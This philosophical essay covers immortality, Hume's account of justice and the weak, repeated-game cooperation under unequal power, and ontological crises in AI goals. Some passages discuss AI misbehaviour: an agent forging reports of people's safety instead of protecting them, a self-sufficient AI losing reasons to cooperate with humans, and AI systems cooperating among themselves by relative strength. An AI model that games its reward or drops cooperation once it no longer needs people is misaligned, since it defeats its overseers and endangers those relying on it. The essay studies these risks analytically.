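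Without a preference for having good things sooner, an immortal could never do what she wants most. Suppose she plans to spend all her savings on one great feast, her savings grow by 5% a year, and a feast costing twice as much is worth twice as much to her. If she does not mind waiting, next year's feast is always better than this year's, so she keeps waiting and never eats. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. If a year's delay instead makes any feast worth 10% less to her, waiting multiplies its present value by 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, so she does better to eat today. A reduction of only 1% a year would not be enough, because 1.05 × 0.99 is still more than 1.

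Many philosophers consider it irrational to prefer things merely because they come sooner. Greene thinks the paradox may justify immortals in having a slight preference of this kind. He also suggests a source of urgency that doesn't depend on it: immortals might devote themselves to helping mortals, whose needs have deadlines.

He also repeats an observation by Niko Kolodny, another critic of Scheffler. Small children care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning new skills, although they hardly understand that they will die. This is good evidence that people can value things without thinking about their own mortality. It is weaker evidence about agents who have no vulnerabilities, because children depend on their parents for nearly everything, and evolution may have made them care about attention for that reason. Psychologists have run experiments on how imagining more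 time changes adults' priorities, but a few extra decades are very different from unlimited time.

### When nobody needs anything done

An immortal might still need to work for her food. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines removing need rather than death. He supposes that people develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well, until they reach a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) contrasts this with more familiar utopias, where people have plenty and don't need jobs. Daniel Smith, a blogger, gives the example of Bill Gates, who doesn't have to work but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym to stay fit. In Bostrom's utopia, technology would keep him healthy without any effort.

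Bostrom thinks a good deal of value could remain even if nobody needed anything. People could still feel pleasure, which can be good without being useful. They could also have experiences worth more than bare contentment, such as understanding a proof or looking at something beautiful. And they could do things for their own sake, as people already do when they dance.

Bostrom also thinks that people could give themselves purposes. A helicopter would not help a woman who sets out to climb a mountain on foot, because her goal includes the effort. Training for the climb becomes useful again. But she chose the goal, so she can drop it when the climb gets hard. His remaining source of purpose is harder to drop because it comes from other people and shared traditions. If a girl wants her father at her recital, a perfect robot copy of him cannot take his place. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia*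 (2024), a review of Bostrom's book, reports that much of the book is about the purposes that social life could provide.

Scheffler gives some support to this emphasis on other people. In his lectures, he imagined choosing between dying sooner while humanity survived and living longer as the only person on earth. He would choose to die sooner, mainly because he thinks almost nothing would matter in a world without other people. If he is right, losing its needs could damage an agent's values less than losing the company of others would. But an agent that kept that company could still be hurt because, as Coeckelbergh argued, caring about someone leaves us open to losing them.

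Critics mainly object that Bostrom has described what would satisfy people like himself. Bayesian Investor thinks he is writing about academics in rich Western societies, whose concern with purpose may come from recent conditions. Bostrom mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. Someone who lived for millions of years might also feel very differently about purpose. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* objects that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare, although he expects technology to make human nature fully malleable.

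This criticism matters a great deal to the question of what an artificial agent would value. People may enjoy company partly because their ancestors needed it to survive, and a mind with a different history might not enjoy it at all. Bostrom has a partial defence, because he presented the book as an exploration rather than a conclusion. According to Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, he compared it to a particle accelerator that smashes values together to show what they are made of. He makes a good case that need is not an essential part of pleasure, understanding or play, but whether an agent would care about any of them depends on the agent.

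### The limits that would have to disappear

Scheffler's conclusion would follow only for an agent that was free of several limits at once. It could not die, even by accident or by choice. All its options would stay open, and mistakes and delays would do it no lasting harm. It could not feel pain, disappointment or loneliness, and would not prefer to have good things sooner. It would also have to be unconcerned about anyone who still had such limits, because caring about them would give it reasons to act before their deadlines.

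Some of these limits could disappear. Engineers might build a software agent that felt no pain and did not mind waiting. It could send one copy of itself to the opera and another to the wedding, and perhaps combine their memories afterwards. But each copy would use energy that the agent could have used for something else, and the agent could still lose every copy at once.

The agent would also permanently lose some opportunities, so no realistic agent would escape structural scarcity altogether. The agent could not attend an event that was already over. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant galaxies are continually passing beyond the reach of any ship that could leave Earth. Even an agent with perfect technology would have to choose which ones to visit while it still could.

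Scarcity gives an agent a reason to rank the things it cares about, but does not make it care about anything. A machine indifferent to everything would not mind losing a galaxy every day. An immortal that did care would have to set priorities, though they might be very different from ours. Ferrero concedes that some of what people cherish may depend on their being fragile animals.

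## Justice and cooperation when one side cannot be hurt

Scarcity gives a single agent a reason to set priorities. David Hume thought it also gives people who live together a reason to be just, and that they would have no reason to be just without it.

In *Of Justice*, a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued for this by imagining people in different circumstances and asking what would happen to justice in each. By justice he meant only the rules that keep possessions secure, let owners transfer them by consent, and require people to keep promises.

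Hume first supposed that nature gave everyone more than they could want. Kindness and friendship would flourish, but "the cautious, jealous virtue of justice would never once have been dreamed of". His evidence was that nobody owns air, and nobody wrongs anyone by breathing a lot of it. Where land is plentiful and water scarce, people may own the water but not the land. Unlimited generosity would also make justice unnecessary. If my neighbour cared about my interests as much as his own, I would not need him to promise me anything.

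Hume thought that extreme scarcity also suspends justice. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever will save them without asking who owns it. He concluded that justice is useful only when goods are moderately scarce and people moderately selfish. Philosophers call these conditions the circumstances of justice.

Hume wrote that by making justice useless "you thereby totally destroy its essence". He moved quickly from the claim that justice would have no purpose without scarcity to the claim that it could not exist without it. He had some grounds for this in the case of property, because people who could always pick up another loaf might never form the idea of "my loaf". But he also assumed that anyone who lost a thing could replace it with another just as good. No amount of plenty would replace the ring that a grandmother carried through a war, and a thief who took it would still wrong her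 family.

### Creatures too weak to resist

Hume also imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that only our compassion would protect them, since we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing we wanted for ourselves.

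Hume's example of creatures too weak to resist us adds rough equality of strength to the circumstances of justice. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that Hume had not mentioned this condition in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, and she thinks he added it after reflecting on relations between men and women. In the *Enquiry*, he says that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, although women could usually break up the men's alliance. He thought that humans do have this kind of power over animals. Europeans, he says, were "tempted" to imagine that they had the same power over Native Americans, and gave up humanity as well as justice in dealing with them.

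The weak creatures are completely vulnerable. The humans are invulnerable only in relation to them, since humans can still hurt each other. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac (2015) says that justice governs people who are vulnerable to each other, while humanity governs how we treat those who cannot hurt us.

Hume's account predicts that an agent loses its reasons to be just to others when they can no longer hurt it. It may keep its humane feelings, because these respond to the suffering of others rather than to danger to itself.

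In another case, Hume imagines that each person could survive and have children without any help. He says such a solitary being would be incapable of justice and would put itself first on every occasion. But he also supposes that this being loves only itself, so we can't tell from this case whether independence alone would end humane feeling, or how someone who needed nobody but was fond of other people would behave.

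Hume's prediction is about people's reasons for being just, and he expected the habit of justice to outlast those reasons. In *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, a section of the *Treatise*, he says that people first follow the rules of property out of self-interest and later attach moral feeling to them, as they do with promises. In a large society the self-interest becomes harder to see, but people still disapprove of injustice because they sympathise with its victims. Parents also teach their children to be honest, and everyone wants a good reputation. Hume writes that "The general rule reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". Someone who became powerful late in life might therefore stay just towards people who could no longer hurt him. Hume gives no similar reason to expect justice from an agent that had always been invulnerable and had never learned the rule.

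Zagorac doubts that humane feeling would protect the weak very well. Hume thought that people can sympathise with any creature that feels, but that they mostly help those close to them. He recognised some duties to help, such as a father's duty to his children, but he generally treated kindness as admirable rather than required. Relying on humane feeling also lets the strong decide what is good for the weak. In an example Zagorac takes from the philosopher Michael Ridge, travellers in an advanced spaceship find a people whose planet faces an ecological disaster. The inhabitants refuse to leave, so the travellers move them by force to another planet where they will live just as well. The travellers act humanely, but they override a decision they would have had to respect among equals.

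### People who cannot contribute

Some philosophers hold that justice is a set of rules that people follow for their mutual advantage. Hume's weak creatures suggest the objection that this view seems to leave out infants and people with severe lifelong disabilities. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, calls this the Vulnerability Objection. In this debate, "the vulnerable" are people who cannot contribute to the benefits of cooperation. Vanderschraaf thinks the objection succeeds against Hume but not against every theory of mutual advantage, because the rules could also benefit people who contribute nothing.

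He supports this with a game, which *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) explains in detail. In each round, chance pairs the players and makes some of them providers, who produce a good. A provider offers part of it to a partner. An active partner can reject the offer and destroy the good, but an inactive partner can do nothing. Players count as innocent if they have always offered half to innocent partners. The rule is to offer half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty, and to reject anything a guilty provider offers. Everyone is sometimes inactive, so everyone can do better under this rule than under one that lets providers keep everything when their partner is inactive. Even a provider who only meets inactive partners gains from the rule if she is inactive herself more than about 29% of the time.

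Eriksson objects that the providers could do better still by sharing with everyone except those who are always inactive, since the same good would be divided among fewer people. She finds nothing in the model that would give self-interested people a reason to choose the more generous rule and to punish anyone who broke it. She also rejects the suggestion that people with severe disabilities contribute by giving love, because nobody's survival should depend on making a provider feel loved.

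*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) distinguishes three objections: that such a theory cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably will not protect them. Vanderschraaf's game answers only the first. Van Schoelandt concedes that there is no guarantee, but replies that one may be too much to ask for.

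A similar problem would arise if one player were expected to share in every round but never needed a share herself. The rule works because players who share expect to need a share later. If she were branded guilty, she would lose only the goods that active partners destroyed, and she would lose nothing if she met only inactive partners.

### Two defences of Hume

Robert Sugden, an economist in Hume's tradition, argues in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (2021) that the objection misunderstands Hume's aim. On his reading, the Hume of the *Treatise* was explaining why people feel moral obligations, not deciding who deserves what. A father's duty to his children comes from natural affection and a debtor's duty to pay comes from a useful convention, but the father's duty is just as strict. Hume also wrote that a rich man has a moral obligation to share with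 those in need. If we owe this to the vulnerable anyway, Sugden sees little point in asking whether we owe it as a matter of justice.

Sugden also explains how a rule based on advantage could come to cover people who offer none. Before Britain had a welfare state, workers in some communities held collections for any workmate who was too sick to work. In his model, a worker who fails to contribute loses his good standing, and the others will not pay for him if he falls ill. The practice can still sustain itself if the others also support members who can never contribute, by always counting them as in good standing, provided there are not too many of them. Sugden doubts that this arrangement is mutually advantageous. But he thinks people could easily move from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can", and that it would be inhumane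 to refuse this change.

His defence works better for weak people than for strong agents. A worker who could never fall ill would not be harmed by losing his good standing. He might still contribute out of sympathy or to avoid his workmates' disapproval, but not out of fear of being left without help.

Pollock (2016), in *Hume and the Problem of Paternalism*, defends Hume with a different reading of his example, in which the creatures fall outside justice because they cannot feel "the pain of dependence", the unease of depending completely on someone more powerful. Feeling it would give them reason to resent their exclusion, but without it they would not feel wronged when humans made decisions for them.

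On this reading, an agent that nobody could hurt would still owe justice to anyone who minded being at its mercy, because justice depends on what the weak side feels. The principle is attractive but fits Hume's text poorly. He says the creatures could never make us feel the *effects* of their resentment, which suggests they do feel resentment. Baier reads the passage this way, describing creatures who resent their position but may be powerless to change it.

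### A repeated game

Vanderschraaf argues in *The Circumstances of Justice*, a chapter of his book *Strategic Justice* (2019), that the conditions usually attributed to Hume are not enough for justice, because they can hold in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both cheat. Cooperation becomes possible if the same players expect to meet again.

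The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* describes two construction firms bidding for city contracts. If both bid high, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one bids low, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both bid low, each gets 1. After each contract, the city offers another with probability δ, so each firm weights the next round's payoff by δ relative to this one's.

Suppose that each firm bids high until the other undercuts it, and then bids low forever. A firm that always cooperates can expect

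3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A firm that undercuts now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. More generally, the threshold is the gain from cheating once (5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoff from cheating and the payoff after cooperation breaks down (5 − 1).

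Now suppose one side becomes less dependent on the other, so it does better than before when cooperation breaks down, while its other payoffs stay the same. If it gets 2.5 instead of 1, its threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If it gets 3, the threshold is 1, and the threat no longer works because any chance that the game will end makes cheating more profitable. A game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so each threshold can also be expressed as a number of rounds.

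| Stronger side's payoff after a breakdown | Lowest weight on the future that sustains cooperation | Average number of rounds this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 | 1 | No finite number |

The weaker side would still be willing to cooperate when the weight on the future is 0.5, but cooperation needs both sides, so the weight must meet the higher of their two thresholds. If the stronger side gets 2.5 after a breakdown and the weight is 0.7, the threat of a breakdown will not keep the stronger side to the bargain, and the weaker side has no reason to trust it. Cooperation then breaks down, and the stronger side loses half a point per round while the weaker side loses two.

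The weaker side might save the arrangement by giving the stronger side half a point after every round in which both cooperate, so that the stronger side gets 3.5 and the weaker side 2.5. The stronger side's threshold would fall to (5 − 3.5)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.6, and the weaker side's would rise to (5 − 2.5)/(5 − 1) = 0.625. They could then cooperate at 0.7, and both would do better than after a breakdown. But the weaker side gives up these points only because it needs the other more. The philosopher John Rawls had such bargains in mind when he wrote, in a line Van Schoelandt quotes, that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice".

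Hume's weak creatures could not even strike such a bargain. The weaker firm can at least bid low, but the creatures have to give up whatever we want. The stronger side would get 5 each round by taking and 3 by cooperating, so it would have no selfish reason to cooperate, however much it valued the future.

### Longer lives

A longer life makes cooperation easier to sustain, the opposite effect from independence, because future rounds count for more. Suppose each side has an 85% chance of surviving until the next round, and neither minds waiting. The chance that both survive is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. A stronger side that gets 2.5 after a breakdown needs this chance to be at least 0.8, so it is too low. If the stronger side becomes immortal, the chance rises to 0.85 and cooperation becomes possible again.

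Freedom from death therefore gives someone who still needs other people more reason to keep their goodwill. Freedom from needing others has the opposite effect, even for a mortal.

But a longer life gives the stronger side no reason to cooperate if it does just as well alone, because it then has nothing to lose from a breakdown. If an immortal's partner is mortal, the partner's lifespan also limits how long they can cooperate. An impatient immortal that cares 10% less about each round than about the one before, like the diner in Greene's example of the postponed feast, can never have a weight on the future above 0.9. That is enough to sustain cooperation if the immortal gets 2.5 after a breakdown, but not if it gets 2.9.

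Valuing the future highly also makes cooperation possible, but not certain. If two immortals expected each other to cheat, both would have reason to cheat, and they could go on doing so forever.

### What the game leaves out

The game has only two players, so nobody else finds out when one of them cheats. In the *Treatise*, Hume says that hardly anything matters more to us than our reputation. Suppose that after a breakdown, other firms refused to deal with the side whose breakdown payoff is 2.5, and that this lost it one point per round. Its payoff would drop to 1.5, and its threshold would fall from 0.8 to about 0.57. Reputation has this effect only if outsiders learn what happened, care about it, and have something the cheat wants. Outsiders may not care, as with slaveholders, who often had good reputations among other slaveholders.

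The stronger side in the game also knows that it will always be stronger. In real life, powerful people fall ill and empires decline. Suppose an agent would usually get 3 after a breakdown, but in each round has a one in four chance of being weak and getting only 1. On average it would get 2.5, so its threshold would be 0.8 rather than 1. Van Schoelandt gives sleep as an everyday example of temporary weakness. Hardly any society holds that people lose their claims to justice when they fall asleep, and a theory of mutual advantage can easily explain why, since everyone has to sleep.

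The players also care only about their own payoffs. Suppose the stronger side needs nobody, so it gets 3 after a breakdown, but it values each point for the weaker side at a quarter of one of its own. Cooperation is then worth 3.75 to it and a breakdown 3.25, while cheating is still worth 5 because the victim gets nothing. The threshold falls from 1 to (5 − 3.75)/(5 − 3.25), or about 0.71. If the stronger side valued the other side's points at more than two-thirds of its own, it would cooperate even if the two would never meet again.

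This supports Hume's view that humanity can restrain someone who has nothing to fear. But the game takes people's level of concern for others as given, and power might change it. Psychologists have tested this by giving people power in the laboratory.

### Artificial persons

In *The Merchant of Venice*, Shylock argues that Jews are like Christians because they too bleed when pricked and die when poisoned. He then warns, "if you wrong us, shall we not revenge?" On Hume's account in the *Enquiry*, only the warning gives others a reason to be just to him. The creatures Hume imagined, who are too weak to resist us, would also bleed and die, and he thought this called for gentleness rather than justice.

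An artificial person might be vulnerable in one of these ways and not in the other. A program that could suffer but could not resist its owners would be in the position of Hume's creatures, keeping what it had only with its owners' permission. Its owners would owe it gentle treatment out of humanity. On Pollock's reading, it would also have a claim to justice if it minded being dependent. If a program felt nothing but could do great damage, people would have Hume's reasons for keeping agreements with it, but no reason for compassion.

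Programs could also become the stronger side. Zagorac mentions the philosopher Brian Barry's comment that humans would be the weak creatures if they met a species with much more advanced technology. A very capable artificial agent could put people in the same position.

An agent with many backups might expect to exist for a very long time. While it needed people to supply its electricity and maintain its machines, its long future would give it a strong reason to cooperate with them. If it learned to do this work itself, it would have much less to lose from a breakdown in cooperation, even with the same long future. People might then have to rely on its humanity. Hume treated humanity as part of human nature, and he did not need to ask whether a mind with a different origin would have it.

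## What happens to a goal when the agent's picture of the world changes

Suppose an artificial agent did have something like Hume's humanity, because its designers gave it the goal of keeping people from harm. The goal would be defined in terms of how the agent's model of the world represented people and harm at the time. If the agent later adopted a different model, it would have to work out what the goal required under the new one.

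Any agent that learns a great deal could face such an ontological crisis. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) imagined an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, that model may not contain atoms, at least not as clear-cut objects. The room is as warm as before, but the agent no longer knows how to calculate its temperature.

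Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal by what the agent senses, such as a reward signal, because a new theory does not change its sensors. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on agents that revise their beliefs about causes, suggests similarly assuming that an agent can always tell how much utility it is getting, whatever else it observes. De Blanc was dissatisfied with such goals. Designers care about what happens in the world, and a signal only stands in for that. An agent that wanted to receive reports of people's safety might find it easier to forge the reports than to keep people safe.

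### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the world changes state, and the agent senses something. The model gives the probability of each change of state and each sensation. The agent's utility function assigns a number to every state of the old model, and de Blanc wanted to extend it to the states of the new model.

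He did this with a mapping, φ, that matches each new state to one or more old states, with a probability for each. The value of a new state *s* is then the average value of the old states *t* that it matches:

U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* given *s*) × U_old(*t*).

To choose φ, he also needed a second mapping, from old states back to new ones. A good pair of mappings passes two tests.

1. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when the new model stands in for the old one.
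2. A state and its translation should lead the agent to expect the same sensations.

De Blanc measured each mismatch by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The best pair of mappings has the smallest total divergence. He reasoned that two models of the same reality should resemble each other, so a translation should preserve as much of their shared structure as it can.

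De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random mappings and improved them in small steps. The table gives the best result from ten runs, and the last column shows the result of applying the same mapping to a different goal.

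| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The mapping has some unavoidable error, because the old corridor is too short to match the new one exactly. In the new model, an agent that moves left from square 5 always arrives at square 4. If it translates square 5 into the old model, moves left there and translates back, it gets square 4 with probability 0.715, and otherwise almost always square 3.

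The agent with de Blanc's original goal should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The other goal gives a stranger result, with the middle square now worth about half as much as the second. Whoever set that goal never considered a corridor with a middle square, so it is hard to say whether this is correct.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The method also requires the agent to keep the same senses and possible movements, and he left open what should happen if these changed.

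The method also doesn't account for why anyone wanted the goal. Suppose the programmer chose the right end because it had a fire exit, and the exit turns out to be in the middle of the longer corridor. If the agent's model does not include the exit, the mapping will still send the agent to the right end, even though the reason for choosing it no longer applies.

### How people manage

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, asked how people cope with the same problem. He imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model of the world made up of ordinary objects such as coins and sofas. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal refers to objects the new model doesn't contain. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Ontological Crisis* points out that an AI that could no longer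 make sense of the world would at least pose no threat, whereas one that kept pursuing its old goals might be very dangerous.

People can still pursue their goals after they learn physics. Wei Dai's explanation is that they keep their old picture of the world, which contains themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and consult physics only for particular purposes. A doctor can calculate a dose of radiation without deciding which arrangements of particles count as pain. He thought this approach was rather clever, but nobody can state the rule people follow. He doubted that the approach would still work if people had huge numbers of copies or merged into group minds. He also took seriously the possibility that no principled rule exists, because evolution put our concepts together piecemeal.

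Some of his readers thought he was worrying about nothing. One said that learning apples are made of atoms had not made them any harder to eat. Another argued that our concepts are already connected to the physical world, because our senses and brains turn physical events into the people and objects we care about. We can keep using that process without knowing how it works. This is a good answer for familiar cases, but it helps only while the process gives a clear result. People normally recognise each other by face, voice and memories, and a perfect copy would pass all these tests.

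Another reader distinguished things that are not fundamental, like apples, from things that are not real. People sometimes give losing faith in God as an example of an ontological crisis. Wei Dai replied that it is a mild one at most, since the new picture is the old one with God removed. How mild it is seems to depend on what role God played in the person's values. A man who kept his promises because God commanded it still knows what a promise is, and has lost only a reason for keeping it. But if his goal was to please God, nothing he does can achieve it.

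### Two recent approaches

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when a concept in one agent's model is certain to have a counterpart in another's. They imagined two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. One agent's variable is certain to be translatable if it accounts for everything the two parts have in common and can be worked out from either part alone.

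Temperature approximately meets both conditions. We can learn the temperature from either half of a container of gas at equilibrium, and once we know it, the details of one half tell us almost nothing more about the other. Any model that explains why the two halves are alike must therefore contain the information we call temperature. This gives some hope for de Blanc's thermostat. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that, in their setting, only variables that meet both conditions have this guarantee, and that some situations contain no such variable.

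Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, were looking for better ways to learn people's values from their feedback. They represented a person's values as a list of features, each with a weight. The value of a course of events *e* is

G(*e*) = Σ (strength of the feature in *e*) × (weight of the feature).

An AI may describe events with different features than a person does. Lang and Forré showed that it can still represent the person's values if some linear formula converts its features into hers in a way that fits her beliefs about the events she observes. Researchers already use a tool of this kind, the sparse autoencoder, to convert a language model's internal activity into features people can understand. Lang and Forré made a preliminary proposal to build on such models.

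### When the facts change but the terms do not

These methods all address an agent that describes the same world in new terms. Becoming invulnerable is usually different, because the agent's circumstances change but the terms it uses may not, just as someone who moves from Norway to the tropics still knows what frost is.

Suppose, using Lang and Forré's formula, that a woman gives a weight of 3 to each person she helps and a weight of 2 to each unit of hardship she accepts for their sake. Helping one person while accepting one unit of hardship is worth 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. If she then becomes so secure that nothing is a hardship for her, the same help is worth 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3. Her weights are the same and she still understands every term, but her hardship is now always zero, so the weight she gives it no longer affects her choices.

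A goal like protecting the weak survives even more easily, because it refers to other people's vulnerability. The immortal who owned the only granary in a famine could identify the hungry as easily as any mortal could, so her own safety would not make the goal of protecting them unclear to her.

Homer's gods also seem to understand death. Apollo knows what it means for a Trojan to die and could understand what his own death would mean, although he will never die. Immortality alone therefore need not cause an ontological crisis. The ability to copy oneself is much more likely to cause one.

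### What "my death" means to an agent with copies

When a person dies, her body stops working, she never speaks again, and nobody with her memories is left to carry on her plans. If we know that one of these has happened, we can usually infer the others. But when a software agent loses one of its ten running copies, that copy stops for good, while the other nine have most of the same memories and continue with the same plans.

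How much the agent should do to protect itself depends on which of these events it counts as its death. Suppose each of its ten copies has a 10% chance of being lost this year. If the agent dies when a particular copy ends, it has a 10% chance of dying and should take considerable trouble to protect that copy. If it dies only when the last copy ends, the chance is 0.1 to the power of 10, or one in ten billion, and it hardly needs to do anything. The second figure assumes that the losses are independent, which rules out a single event that deletes every copy.

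Researchers have not agreed on how to count such agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an AI that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, and asks whether they are one agent or seventeen. The options it discusses include counting types of model, running instances, or groups with the same goal, but it considers the question unsolved. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats each running instance as a separate subject, though it allows that instances sharing information might form a larger whole. That view is about whom people might wrong by deleting a copy, and it leaves open which copies the agent should care about.

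The philosopher Derek Parfit would have questioned whether the agent needed an answer. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) summarises his view that psychological connection, not identity, is what matters in survival. This connection comes in degrees, and someone who accepts his view may fear death less. An agent that agreed with Parfit could ask how much of what it cared about would continue, without settling whether a given copy was really itself. But this would replace its old goal of staying alive with a different one. De Blanc's method could not choose between the candidates either, since it assumes a single agent with a fixed set of sensors.

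When the meaning of "death" changes, the meanings of other terms change too. Suppose a copy enters a burning building to rescue a child and does not come out, but the agent had saved a backup a minute earlier. If only the end of the last copy counts as death, the agent has lost a machine and one minute of memories, but if each copy has its own life, that copy gave up its life for the child. The table applies to a software agent that has many copies and ample supplies and needs no help from people.

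| Value | Does its main term survive? | What the term now covers |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weak | Yes | Anyone who can still come to harm. |
| Honesty | Yes | Anyone the agent could mislead. |
| Thrift | Yes | Waste and shortage mean what they did, but only other people run short. |
| Keeping promises | Yes, for a promise made by one agent to another | If the agent makes copies after promising, it is unclear which of them must deliver. |
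| Courage | Needs reinterpretation | Danger could mean a threat to one copy, to all of them, or to the agent's projects. |
| Self-sacrifice | Needs reinterpretation | The cost could be a copy's whole life or a few lost memories. |
| Staying alive | Needs reinterpretation | Death could be the end of one copy, of the last copy, or of the agent's plans. |
| Giving each person an equal vote | Needs reinterpretation | A person who made a thousand copies could have one vote or a thousand and one. |

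The values in the upper half mostly concern what happens to others. Three values in the lower half concern what the agent itself risks or gives up, and equal voting is in that half because it requires us to count people. A value can still keep its meaning but lose its justification, as thrift would for the agent's own supplies.

### Values outside the conditions that formed them

Wei Dai makes a separate argument that applies even when every term keeps its meaning. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those in their training data, and tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make an image classifier fail. He saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. If AI gave people great power very quickly, or put them in very unfamiliar situations, their moral development might not keep up, and their judgments might become almost random. The comparison led him to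 suspect that people behave sensibly only within a small range of conditions and badly outside it, whereas he had once thought of human failures as occasional bugs.

Later work supports parts of this comparison. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* argues that AI systems in general use will inevitably meet unfamiliar conditions, and that no reward function fixed in advance can handle all the resulting uncertainty. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that most human values depend heavily on context, so an unprecedented situation offers no earlier cases to generalise from. Neither shows that people's values break down when their lives become safe.

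Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed because people can reason explicitly and notice when a case is strange. Human reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from those in which it evolved, while image classifiers can fail on pictures that closely resemble their training data. Wei Dai replied that explicit reasoning can go wrong for a long time, and that people can find terrible arguments persuasive. He gave Nazism and cults as examples.

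Another critic trusted instinct more than reasoning, arguing that if a grand theory implies we should kill a whole class of people, the gut feeling that this is wrong protects us. Wei Dai answered that instincts also come from a narrow range of experience. He asked how we would instinctively judge whether to switch off a computer game that had accidentally evolved creatures that seemed conscious. He came to think that we should check instinct and reasoning against each other, though both can fail in the same direction.

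A more basic objection was that a person's values cannot be mistaken by their own standard. The critic expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Wei Dai suggested in reply that our values apply to our mental models of situations, and that we cannot model a situation at all if it is too alien. This brings part of his argument back to de Blanc's problem.

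The problem of a changing picture of the world does not cover sudden power, because a new dictator already knows what cruelty is. Wei Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still includes the danger that power would corrupt people's values, and adds that power might instead reveal what those values had been all along. If power does reveal them, some of the decency of ordinary people was only caution. One reader was more worried about how to govern an elite that no longer needed other people.

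Values might also change through competition. Wei Dai suspected that powerful AI systems would cooperate well with each other, but on terms that reflected their relative strength and favoured systems with simple goals over those with complex and uncertain ones. Shah found this plausible in *Alignment Newsletter 38* but was not confident.

As a safeguard, Wei Dai proposed basing an AI's goals on what people would want if they could think in a safe, familiar place with their basic needs met. Shah at first objected that he would often trust people who were in a situation over people reasoning about it from a distance. He gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it himself. Wei Dai replied that people in the safe place could choose to have such experiences when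 they were ready, and Shah withdrew the objection. Wei Dai's reply works only for those who can still be hurt, because an agent that could not feel panic or pain could not test its judgment as Hitchens did, even though it would know what the word "torture" meant.

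## How a value learned as a means comes to be held for its own sake

An agent that can never run short does not need thrift, but it may keep saving if it has come to value saving for its own sake. Psychologists and philosophers have explained in different ways how a means can become an end.

### Motives that outgrow their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) opposed theories that traced every adult motive to a few instincts or childhood needs. The psychologist William McDougall, for instance, attributed a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac to the parental instinct. Allport thought adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then continue without them, as a tree grows from a seed but later no longer depends on it.

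One of Allport's examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for it now that he is a rich banker. A miser who learned thrift in poverty hoards more as he gets older, though he is no longer poor. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when high standards lose him money. Allport also describes a young mother who doesn't want her child but looks after it because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in old age. She comes to love the child. Years later her son is a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours blame her for indulging him, but she stands by him.

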